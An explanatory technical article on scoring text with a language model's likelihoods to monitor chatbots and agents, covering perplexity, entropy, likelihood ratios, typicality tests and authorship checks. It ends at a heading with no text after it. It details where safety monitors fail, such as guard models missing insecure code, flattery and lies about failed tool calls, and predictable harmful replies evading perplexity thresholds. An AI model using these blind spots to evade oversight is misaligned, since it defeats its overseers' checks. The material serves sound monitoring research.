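# Using One Language Model's Likelihoods to Monitor Text It Did Not Write

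## Likelihoods and what a monitor asks of them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by drawing one piece after another from those probabilities. The same probabilities can also score text that the model did not write, such as a person's email, an answer from another company's chatbot or a software agent's log. Text gets a higher probability when the model can predict more of it.

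A company can use these scores to monitor a chatbot that answers thousands of questions an hour, which is too many answers for people to read. A second model scores each answer, and only answers whose scores cross a threshold go to a person or a slower check. Gorbett and Jana (2026) propose this kind of triage in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. In their example, Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, answers 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, reads the answer and gives "1942" a low probability, which is a cue to check it more closely. Qwen does this without being given the correct answer or having to write one.

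The scorer is the model whose probabilities the monitor uses, and the author is the person or model that wrote the text. Most problems with these monitors start because the scorer is not the author. The scorer learned its probabilities from one body of text, and the monitor applies them to another.

### From tokens to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that range from a single byte to a whole word or more, all from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 sequential steps. Scoring takes less computation because the text already exists. One forward pass, a single run of the network, gives the probabilities at all positions at once, and the program looks up the probability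 of each token that actually came next. Gorbett and Jana estimate that having the second model write its own answer of *T* tokens takes up to *T* times as much computation as scoring an existing one.

Write the text as $w_1 \dots w_T$ and the scorer as $p$. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities:

$$\log p(w_1 \dots w_T) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The surprisal of one token is the same quantity with the sign turned round, so that unexpected tokens get large values:

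$$s_i = -\log p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i\right)$$

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A monitor that scores an answer usually conditions on the question but sums surprisal only over the answer's tokens, so the result measures how surprising the answer is given the question.

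If the scorer gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/64, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 6 bits. The log-likelihood is −10 bits (the scorer gives the whole string a probability of 1 in 1,024), the average surprisal is 2.5 bits, and the perplexity is 5.66. If the last token also had probability 1/2, the average would be 1.25 bits and the perplexity 2.38. The one unlikely token therefore doubles the average surprisal and more than doubles the perplexity, but in a text of four hundred tokens it would barely change either.

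Whether 6 bits is a lot depends on what else could have come at that point. Entropy measures this. It is the average surprisal that a distribution expects of its own samples:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) \log p(v \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the scorer spread its probability evenly over 64 tokens, the entropy is 6 bits, and a surprisal of 6 is exactly what it expected. If it gave one token 63/64 and the other 1/64, the entropy is about 0.12 bits, and the same surprisal is a shock. Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026), in *DMAP*, call this the problem of contextualization: a token's probability means little without the number of reasonable alternatives. It holds for whole documents too, since a per-token score that is ordinary for fiction may be high for an essay about chemistry.

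A text's perplexity also depends on how the text is fed to the model. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so a longer text has to be processed in parts. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares two ways of doing this, using a version of GPT-2 that can take in 1,024 tokens. Separate chunks gave a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard test text. Overlapping windows, which leave the model more context for most predictions, gave 16.44 on the same text. A threshold chosen under one procedure will therefore not apply to the other.

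### The questions behind the number

People who monitor text want answers to several questions, and they tend to put all of them to the same score:

- Who wrote this?
- Is it correct?
- Is it unusual?
- Is it unsafe?
- Does its author believe it?

A likelihood directly answers none of them. What it does answer is narrower: how well did this scorer, with this context, predict these tokens?

Low perplexity is consistent with machine authorship, but also with clichéd human writing. A likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that two models or hypotheses assign to the same text, is a better tool for judging authorship. But it only ranks the candidates being compared, and the real author may not be among them.

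Likelihood does not measure correctness either. A false sentence can be very predictable if enough people repeat it. Unexpected wording can also make a true sentence less likely, and Gorbett and Jana concede that their perplexity score can penalise an answer's phrasing when the scorer would have worded it differently. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, for models that process strings of bits, that when a model is highly confident on one input, there can be other inputs that it gets wrong with no visible effect on perplexity.

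Safety and unusualness are distinct but easily confused. Instructions for making a poison may be entirely predictable given the request, while a harmless poem in an odd metre is less predictable. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate detector for each property. A guard model, which is a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, assesses safety, and another detector checks whether the text is familiar.

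The scorer has access only to the text, not to what the author believes. An author can lie in ordinary words, so a lie need not have a low likelihood. This is one reason some lie detectors use activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input.

Of the five, "is it unusual?" comes closest to what a likelihood measures. But unusual compared with what?

### Three things "off-distribution" can mean

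Researchers call text off-distribution when it differs from some reference body of text, but they do not always specify which one. They use the term for at least three different mismatches.

When text is unlike the scorer's training data, such as text in a rare language or in a file format that hardly appeared in that data, the scorer's probabilities are based on little evidence.

Text may also get a low likelihood because it is unlike what the scorer would write. This is common even when the training data contains plenty of similar text. A base model is pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. An instruction-tuned model is then trained further to answer requests helpfully, so its probabilities lean towards an assistant's replies. Such a model may have been trained on millions of angry forum posts and still give a new one a low probability.

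Text is on-policy for a model when that model generated it, and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. If a program samples each token strictly according to a model's probabilities, and the same model then scores the text, likely and unlikely tokens will appear in the proportions those probabilities predict. Kempton and colleagues prove a version of this and turn it into a test. They used Mistral 7B to score text written by Llama 3.1 8B, another base model of similar size. After 10,000 tokens, the chance that pure sampling from Mistral would have produced a pattern this uneven was below one in ten billion. Even a model's own text may not match its raw probabilities if the program samples differently, for instance by drawing only from the 50 most likely tokens.

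Off-policy text need not look more surprising than on-policy text, either. Kempton and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small base model, to score text from several sources. Text from the base version of Mistral 7B contained too many tokens that OPT ranked as unlikely, while text from Mistral's instruction-tuned version and from ChatGPT contained too many it ranked as likely. A monitor that uses high perplexity to identify off-policy text would therefore mistake the instruction-tuned Mistral and ChatGPT text for on-policy text.

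The remaining mismatch occurs when text is unlike the data used to train the detector built on the scorer, or to set its threshold. The scorer itself may still model the text well. Feng and colleagues designed their benchmark around this case. They trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misconduct absent from that set, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about failed function calls. They acknowledge that the underlying models' pretraining data probably included such misconduct. When a monitor missed it, the cause was therefore more likely the monitor's narrow training set than a gap in the underlying model's pretraining.

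The three can overlap. One of the detectors in that benchmark is a language model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, and it flags conversations with high perplexity. A conversation unlike those in the safe set therefore differs from both the scorer's most recent training data and the data used to set the threshold. The operator cannot tell from a high score which of these differences caused it.

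### Measuring whether a detector works

This literature often reports AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case, such as a wrong answer, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than not. For example, Kempton and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text, on passages that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in the style of news articles. The detector's AUROC was 0.702 when the model sampled from its 50 most likely tokens, but 0.200 when the model sampled from its full distribution. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not fix this, because the operator does not know in advance how the incoming text was sampled.

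AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it handy for comparing methods. A working monitor does need one, and reviewers' time is short. So safety researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, the share of bad cases caught when the threshold lets only a set share of good cases be flagged. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that

$$P_{x \sim \text{safe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha$$

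where $S(x)$ is the detector's score for conversation $x$ and the safe conversations resemble the training set. They mostly use $\alpha = 0.01$. At that setting, a guard model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of only about 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. It caught none of the insecure code.

AUROC can be high even when a detector catches little at a low false positive rate. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score higher than every harmful text, and the other 98% score lower than every harmful text. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold with a 1% false positive rate falls within that top 2% and catches no harmful text. Detectors of improbable text are vulnerable to this problem because some harmless text is very odd. The 1% rate also applies only to the conversations used to set the threshold, so a monitor applied to another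 author's text may flag a much higher or lower share of harmless texts.

### Tokenizers and access

A scorer can only read text through its own tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens, and different models cut the same text differently. Average surprisal per token therefore can't be compared across scorers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates the problem with models that have learned nothing and give every token equal probability. Such a model's surprisal per token is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so the smallest vocabulary gives the lowest score. The usual fix is to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text instead. But among untrained models, this measure also varies with the tokenizer. On English web text, it is lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary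 size, 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

*Ask a Local* (2025) tries a workaround for monitors that use several scorers. It rescales each model's perplexities on the answer by the mean and spread of that model's perplexities on the question, which is not suspected of being made up, and then compares the models. This seems sensible, but it assumes that the models differ on the answer in the same way as on the question.

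Comparing two models token by token is harder still. In *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025) give the example of the prompt "111+11=12". Llama 3 will never continue it with "2", because its tokenizer treats "122" as a single token. Anyone who fed it the pieces from another model's tokenizer would wrongly conclude that it gives the correct sum zero probability. Phan and colleagues offer algorithms that convert one model's probabilities to another's vocabulary. The exact conversion is slow in the general case, and they also provide a faster approximation.

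Comparing the total probability of the whole string avoids most of this but leaves a small error. A model assigns some probability to nonstandard tokenizations of the same string, and, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, common practice counts only the standard one.

The other limit is access. Software for running open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, will usually score supplied text. In vLLM, a popular program of this type, the setting is `prompt_logprobs`, and *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a thread on its forum, lists perplexity among the uses. Large commercial services mostly return less:

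- OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers log-probabilities for output tokens only, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's *Chat Completions*, a token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder −9999.0. One of those in a hundred-token answer would add about 100 to the average surprisal.
- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for log-probabilities as "Ignored".
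- Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes log-probabilities for the tokens that the model chose for its output. When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why newer models returned none, the reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models.

Asking a closed model to repeat the text does not get around the restriction, because the probabilities would then measure how well it copies. Some hosted services are exceptions, such as Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools and includes a `prompt_logprobs` field in its interface. But *Perplexity*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists only two model providers that support the software's perplexity scorers, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker, and SageMaker only when it runs vLLM. An outside monitor will therefore nearly always use an open-weight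 scorer, whoever wrote the text. The developer of a closed model does not face this limit with its own systems.

The same manual page advises sending raw text without a chat template because the template's markers, which separate the user's turns from the assistant's, distort the scores. This advice suits a base model, but an instruction-tuned scorer was trained on conversations with those markers, so omitting them puts even a familiar conversation into an unfamiliar format.

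## Why likelihood misleads on text from another source

Even a scorer with the right tokenizer and a perfect model of its training data can give foreign text (text from another source) a higher likelihood than familiar text.

### Two quantities in one number

From here on, $q$ stands for the scorer and $p$ for the author, and each is a probability distribution over what comes next. When $p$ writes and $q$ scores, the average surprisal is

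$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The middle step adds and subtracts the same term. $H(p)$ is the author's entropy, which is high when the author's writing is varied. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal from using $q$ instead of $p$ to score text drawn from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The identity holds at each position in a text, given the tokens so far, so it also holds for the average over a whole text.

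The divergence measures how foreign a text is to the scorer. The score is the sum of this divergence and the author's entropy, so the score alone is not enough to work out how much came from each.

Take a language with three letters, and a scorer that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every position. This is how it scores its own text and the text of three other authors, in bits per letter:

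| Author's probabilities for A, B, C | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (the scorer itself) | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 (mostly C) | 1.16 | 1.50 | 2.66 |
| 0.77, 0, 0.23 (never B) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1.16 |

The always-A author's text has less than half the average surprisal of the scorer's own text, so a monitor that flags high surprisal would never flag it. The same monitor would flag the mostly-C author's text, which is exactly as varied as the scorer's but favors different letters. The never-B author's text has the same average surprisal as the scorer's, so no threshold on that average can separate the two.

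On average, text from another source $p$ gets a higher log-likelihood from the scorer $q$ than the scorer's own text does whenever $H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) < H(q)$. This is more likely when the source has low entropy, as some real sources do. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that alignment tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, significantly reduces the number of plausible ways a text can continue. A base model that scores an assistant's text is therefore scoring low-entropy text. This fits the finding by Kempton and colleagues that OPT-125m ranked too many of ChatGPT's tokens as likely.

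### House numbers and photographs

Researchers found this problem with images. An old proposal for detecting unfamiliar inputs was to train a model on familiar data and flag anything to which it gave a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, a measure of the average surprisal of an image's colour values, while the house numbers averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it had never trained on house numbers.

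The same result appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

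*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains the asymmetry with the identity above. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so they presumably have lower entropy, which can raise their average likelihood by more than the divergence lowers it. If the gap in average likelihood is large compared with the spread of individual scores, nearly every house number will score higher than nearly every photograph.

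This cannot be the whole explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if CIFAR-10's true distribution never produced a house number, a perfect model of it would give house numbers zero probability, making the divergence infinite. Real models give them high likelihoods, so an imperfect fit may be part of the cause. *Resultant* (2024) adds that complexity does not explain failures between two equally complex datasets, and treats the fundamental causes as unresolved.

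A later experiment suggests that the networks themselves are part of the cause. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, trained several kinds of image model on a single complicated CIFAR-10 picture. The models still tended to rank simple pictures as the most probable. iGPT's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.94 with that of a model trained on the full dataset. Lu and colleagues report the same preference in language models, which give high likelihoods to repetitive or nearly meaningless strings, though their main experiments use images.

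The failure can be just as bad on text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated posts from online newsgroups as familiar and short sentences from film reviews as foreign. Raw likelihoods from Llama 2 7B gave an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that the review sentences almost always received higher likelihoods than the newsgroup posts. This happened because the posts were longer and so had far more total surprisal. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove much of this effect, but the average would still depend on how varied the author's writing is from one token to the next.

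Likelihood can detect some kinds of text from another source. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares it with a classifier's confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was better than confidence at detecting changes in background, such as genre or style, and worse at detecting changes in meaning. Both generally failed on "challenge" data. A monitor built on likelihood may therefore detect that a text comes from a different kind of document but miss that its content is new.

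### Looking for typical text

The most probable hundred-letter text in the three-letter language is a hundred As. This text has a probability of $0.7^{100}$ under the scorer, about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so the scorer will practically never generate it. It will usually generate a text with roughly seventy As, twenty Bs and ten Cs. Any one such text is far less probable than the hundred As, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all the probability. Information theorists call this collection the typical set, which contains the texts whose average surprisal is close to the entropy of their source.

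Something similar happens with images. A bell curve over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture is densest at its centre, but random draws from it land about 55 standard deviations away, in a thin shell. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains the house numbers by proposing that simple images can lie in high-density regions so thin that the model almost never samples from them.

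This suggests flagging text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test. For a batch of $M$ items it computes

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log q(x_m) - H(q)\right|$$

and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. They estimated $H(q)$ from the model's average surprisal on its training data, and set the threshold so that about 99% of familiar batches would pass. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number images in batches of two and all of them in batches of ten. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

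The test assumes that foreign data has a different average surprisal. This assumption can fail, as the example of the author who never uses B shows, and it also fails on real data. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only about 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 pictures per batch. Kempton and colleagues' test would detect the missing Bs because it uses the whole pattern of likely and unlikely tokens.

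A long text contains enough tokens to serve as its own batch. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that when a language model samples a long text, the average surprisal converges to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. The entropy to compare against is therefore lower for a formulaic passage than for an inventive one.

They then used Llama 3.1 8B to score text it had not written. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT were both several standard deviations more surprising than Llama's entropies implied. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations less surprising, because Llama had memorised them. A monitor that flagged only high surprisal would have missed both excerpts. Four texts are too few to give an error rate. The direction of the deviation depends on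 the scorer as well as the author. ChatGPT's text was more surprising than expected under Llama, while Kempton and colleagues found other ChatGPT text more predictable than expected under OPT-125m.

Some later work keeps the typical set but abandons likelihoods. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compares a text's embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, with those of text known to be safe.

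### Cancelling the entropy

If the entropy of the incoming data distorts the score, one remedy is to estimate it and subtract it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used ordinary image compression for this. A simple picture compresses to a small file, so the file size $L(x)$ is a rough measure of complexity. Their score is

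$$S(x) = -\log_2 q(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high score means that $q$ predicts the picture poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

The correction helped less when the foreign images were similar to the familiar ones. With a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. On a third set, TinyImageNet, it fell from 0.642 to 0.589. Lu and colleagues later tested a correction of this kind within CIFAR-10 and found that the corrected score still ranked pictures almost entirely by simplicity, with a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking by compressed file size. The correction can therefore change which images are classed as foreign without removing the bias. Researchers are still working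 on the entropy problem in image models. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) distorts unfamiliar inputs more strongly than familiar ones, which raises their entropy and so lowers their likelihood.

Serrà and colleagues did not test the correction on text, and say only that suitable compressors should exist. A program like gzip saves space by finding repeated strings, and a two-hundred-word answer contains little repetition. Another language model compresses short text much better, since surprisal in bits is the length of the code an ideal compressor would need. Using a second language model as the compressor turns the correction into a likelihood ratio.

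Call the second model $r$, the reference. Its log-probability minus the scorer's is, on average over text by $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log r(x) - \log q(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$$

The author's entropy appears in both surprisals, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem think this may be why likelihood ratios work well. Zhang and colleagues use a fine-tuned language model as $q$ and the pretrained base model it came from as $r$. If the base model predicts a text better than the fine-tuned model, the text is probably unlike the fine-tuning data. This method needs no extra training if both models are already available, and the two normally share a tokenizer.

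The ratio raised the AUROC on the newsgroup posts and film reviews from 0.008 to 1.000. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ratio on requests to a voice assistant, with two of the seven kinds of request left out of the fine-tuning data, and the AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.993. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 familiar categories of request, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.917, but another method reached 0.982 by using the category labels.

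The likelihood ratio gave mixed results on spam. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only on legitimate messages, then used the ratio between the fine-tuned and base models to detect spam. On the Enron emails, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for plain likelihood. On mobile phone text messages it did worse than plain likelihood, with 0.866 against 0.960, which they attribute to deliberate misspellings. The base model is supposed to represent everything the fine-tuned model does not cover, but it was trained on ordinary language. Both models are therefore likely to give odd spellings a low probability, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels the signal that plain likelihood would have used.

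The ratio's performance also depends on which text it covers. One test used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, with mathematical questions as the familiar text and yes-or-no questions on general topics as the foreign text. The AUROC was 0.130 when the ratio was calculated on the questions alone, and 0.751 when it was calculated on MetaMath's answers given the questions. In a similar test with a legal model, scoring the answer given the question yielded 0.131, while scoring the answer without the question yielded 0.888. An operator would have had trouble predicting which text to score.

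In theory, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test if $q$ and $r$ are the true distributions of familiar and foreign text. A monitor's operator rarely knows the distribution of foreign text, and a poor guess can make the test miss some of it. Suppose the reference in the three-letter language gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The scorer's own text then gets an average ratio score of −0.25 bits per letter and the always-A author gets +0.36, so the ratio detects an author that plain surprisal missed. But the mostly-C author, which plain surprisal detected easily, gets −0.83 and looks more familiar than the scorer's own text.

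The same logic applies to detectors of machine-written text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that perplexity alone gives only part of the ratio such a detector needs, and that perplexity therefore ranks text by how typical it is under the reference model.

### One wrong bit in a long string

Most of these scores are sums or averages over tokens, so one serious error can have little effect on the score when many other tokens are well predicted. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* contains a theorem about an extreme case, in which a model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol and has to copy the string. The theorem has three conditions.

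- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. This is a technical requirement on how the model represents the order of tokens, and most methods in common use meet it.
- The model always outputs the bit it considers most probable, which is known as greedy decoding.
- There is an infinite bitstring $\alpha$ such that the model can copy its first $N$ bits, for every $N$, and gives each correct bit a probability above 1/2 by at least some fixed margin.

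Write $\alpha_N$ for the first $N$ bits and $\ell$ for log-perplexity, the average surprisal of the correct output. Then for any tolerance $\xi > 0$ and every large enough $N$, there is another string $\beta_N$ of the same length that the model copies wrongly even though

$$|\ell(\alpha_N) - \ell(\beta_N)| < \xi$$

If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty, its log-perplexity on these miscopied strings tends to zero.

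The proof constructs $\beta_N$ by flipping one bit of $\alpha_N$. An earlier theorem about these Transformers shows that two inputs of equal length produce nearly the same output probabilities if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One bit is a small enough fraction of a long enough string, so the model reproduces $\alpha_N$ when it receives $\beta_N$ and gets the flipped bit wrong. The correct bit has a high surprisal at that position, but the proof assumes a lower limit on probabilities, which caps the surprisal. Averaging divides it by $N$, so its contribution shrinks as the string grows.

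The experiments compared a string of 0s with a string of 0s ending in a 1. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early.

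The paper separately argues that choosing between models by perplexity can favour the less accurate one, because a confident mistake has a very high surprisal. Suppose one model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Another gets 85% right and always gives its answer a probability of 85%. The correct answers have an average surprisal of 0.68 bits under the more accurate model and 0.61 under the less accurate one, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity.

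To see how often this happens, the researchers trained a Transformer to tell whether a bitstring contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to predict better, and the correlation between log-perplexity and the score for correct predictions was −0.94. On 128-bit strings, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive. The copy that predicted these long strings best had one of the highest perplexities on them.

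The theorem is indirect evidence about monitoring. It concerns a model's own mistakes and the perplexity of the correct output, whereas a monitor scores text from another source and usually has no correct output to compare it with. The theorem also proves only that such errors exist, not how common they are. Averaging has the same effect in monitoring, though, so one false date in a long and otherwise predictable report will hardly change the report's perplexity, whichever model scores it.

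### Instructions the scorer never received

The calculations so far assume that the scorer and the author have the same context. In practice, a monitor may have only the output. An author given instructions $c$ writes according to $p(x \mid c)$, while a scorer without them computes $q(x)$. These are different probabilities, even if the scorer and the author are the same model.

*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) cites the request "Write about a capybara astronomer" from earlier work. A model given this request is likely to use the word "capybara" early in its reply, but a scorer that has only the reply assigns the word a very low probability.

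The size of this effect has an exact expression in an ideal case. Suppose the scorer's probabilities are the correct average over every instruction the author might receive. The missing instructions then add, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\right] = I(x; c)$$

to the surprisal of the text. The right-hand side is the mutual information between instructions and text, which measures how much one reveals about the other. So the more closely an author follows specific instructions, the stranger its text looks to a scorer that does not have them.

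Taguchi and colleagues tested how access to the prompt affects detectors of machine-written text. Llama 2 7B Chat summarised news articles, and GPT-2 XL scored the summaries along with human-written text. Using log-likelihood to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 0.474 without the prompts and 0.998 with them. These results probably exaggerate the benefit of having the prompts, because the researchers supplied them only for the machine-written texts. Each prompt also contained the article itself, which makes its summary much easier to predict.

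Even generic context can change the scores greatly. In *Glimpse* (2024), which uses GPT-4 as a scorer, detection accuracy ranged from 0.7289 with an empty prompt to 0.9682 with one of a few handwritten prompts. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) began each text with a standard introduction describing the text as an AI assistant's reply to a user. In base models from four families, this raised the likelihood of machine-written text more than that of human-written text. The method in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) instead removes context, comparing each token's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only the last few tokens.

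Giving a safety monitor the instructions that the text's author received does not always help it if it looks for improbable text, because a harmful reply can be quite predictable given the request.

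## Deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text

Many of these problems shrink when the task is to tell whether one particular model wrote a text and the monitor has that model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The monitor can then score the text with the suspected model itself, comparing each token with what that model would have written.

### Testing for a known author

AI hosting companies that sell access to open-weight models can cut costs by quietly running a smaller model than the customer chose, or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Miao and Fang (2025), in *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services*, propose a test that customers can run on their own computers. Customers collect answers from the service and score them with a genuine copy of the model they chose.

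The test assumes greedy decoding, so every token in an honest answer should be the one that the genuine model ranks first. Write $q(w_i)$ for that model's probability for the token at position $i$, given the tokens before it. The token's confidence is

$$c_i = \exp\left(\frac{\log q(w_i) - \max_v \log q(v)}{\max(ki,\,1)}\right)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $k$ is 0.05. For the first 20 tokens the denominator is 1, and the confidence is simply the probability of the token that appeared divided by the probability of the top-ranked token. A match gives 1. If the token that appeared had a probability of 0.3 and the top-ranked one 0.4, the confidence is 0.75. Tiny rounding differences between computers build up over a long answer, so the denominator grows to make the test more forgiving. At position 200, the same mismatch gives 0.97.

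The test then multiplies the confidences within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the lowest product as the score for the whole answer. Unlike an average, this score doesn't let a long run of matching tokens offset a short run of mismatches.

Miao and Fang tried this on 1,000 prompts with each of three large models. When the service ran the right model, nearly every answer from OPT-66B scored above 0.99. For Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, about 70% of answers scored above 0.99 and nearly all scored above 0.9, even when the service and the customer used different types of graphics processor. Smaller models from the same families were easy to tell apart from the genuine ones, because their scores were spread between 0 and 1 or partly bunched near 0. Quantised copies were harder to detect because many of their answers still scored close to 1, so a customer would have to compare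 the scores of many answers instead of judging a single one.

Average log-probability did not clearly separate the genuine models from the substitutes, even though the scorer had exactly the right weights. Neither did entropy or the other standard measures Miao and Fang tried. A substitute can choose different tokens and still write text as predictable as the genuine model's.

The method needs only modest computing power. A consumer graphics card could score a 1,024-token answer in under four seconds on average by loading OPT-66B from disk in pieces. The method's reliance on greedy decoding is a more serious restriction, since many services pick tokens at random. Miao and Fang suggest asking the service to return its top-ranked token at every step along with the answer, which requires the service's cooperation.

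The *DMAP* test by Kempton and colleagues handles random sampling without that cooperation, provided the monitor knows the sampling settings. At each position, it lays the scorer's vocabulary along a line from 0 to 1, from the most to the least probable token, and gives each token a stretch as long as its probability. It then picks a random point within the stretch belonging to the token that actually appeared. If the scorer's distribution produced the text, a token with probability 0.2 covers a fifth of the line and appears a fifth of the time, so the points spread evenly. To measure unevenness, the test divides the line into $K$ equal bins and computes

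$$\chi^2 = TK\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(f_j - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $f_j$ is the share of points in bin $j$. Standard statistical tables give the chance of a value this large if the suspected model wrote the text. Kempton and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per bin, so the test says little about a one-line answer.

### Scores for an unknown author

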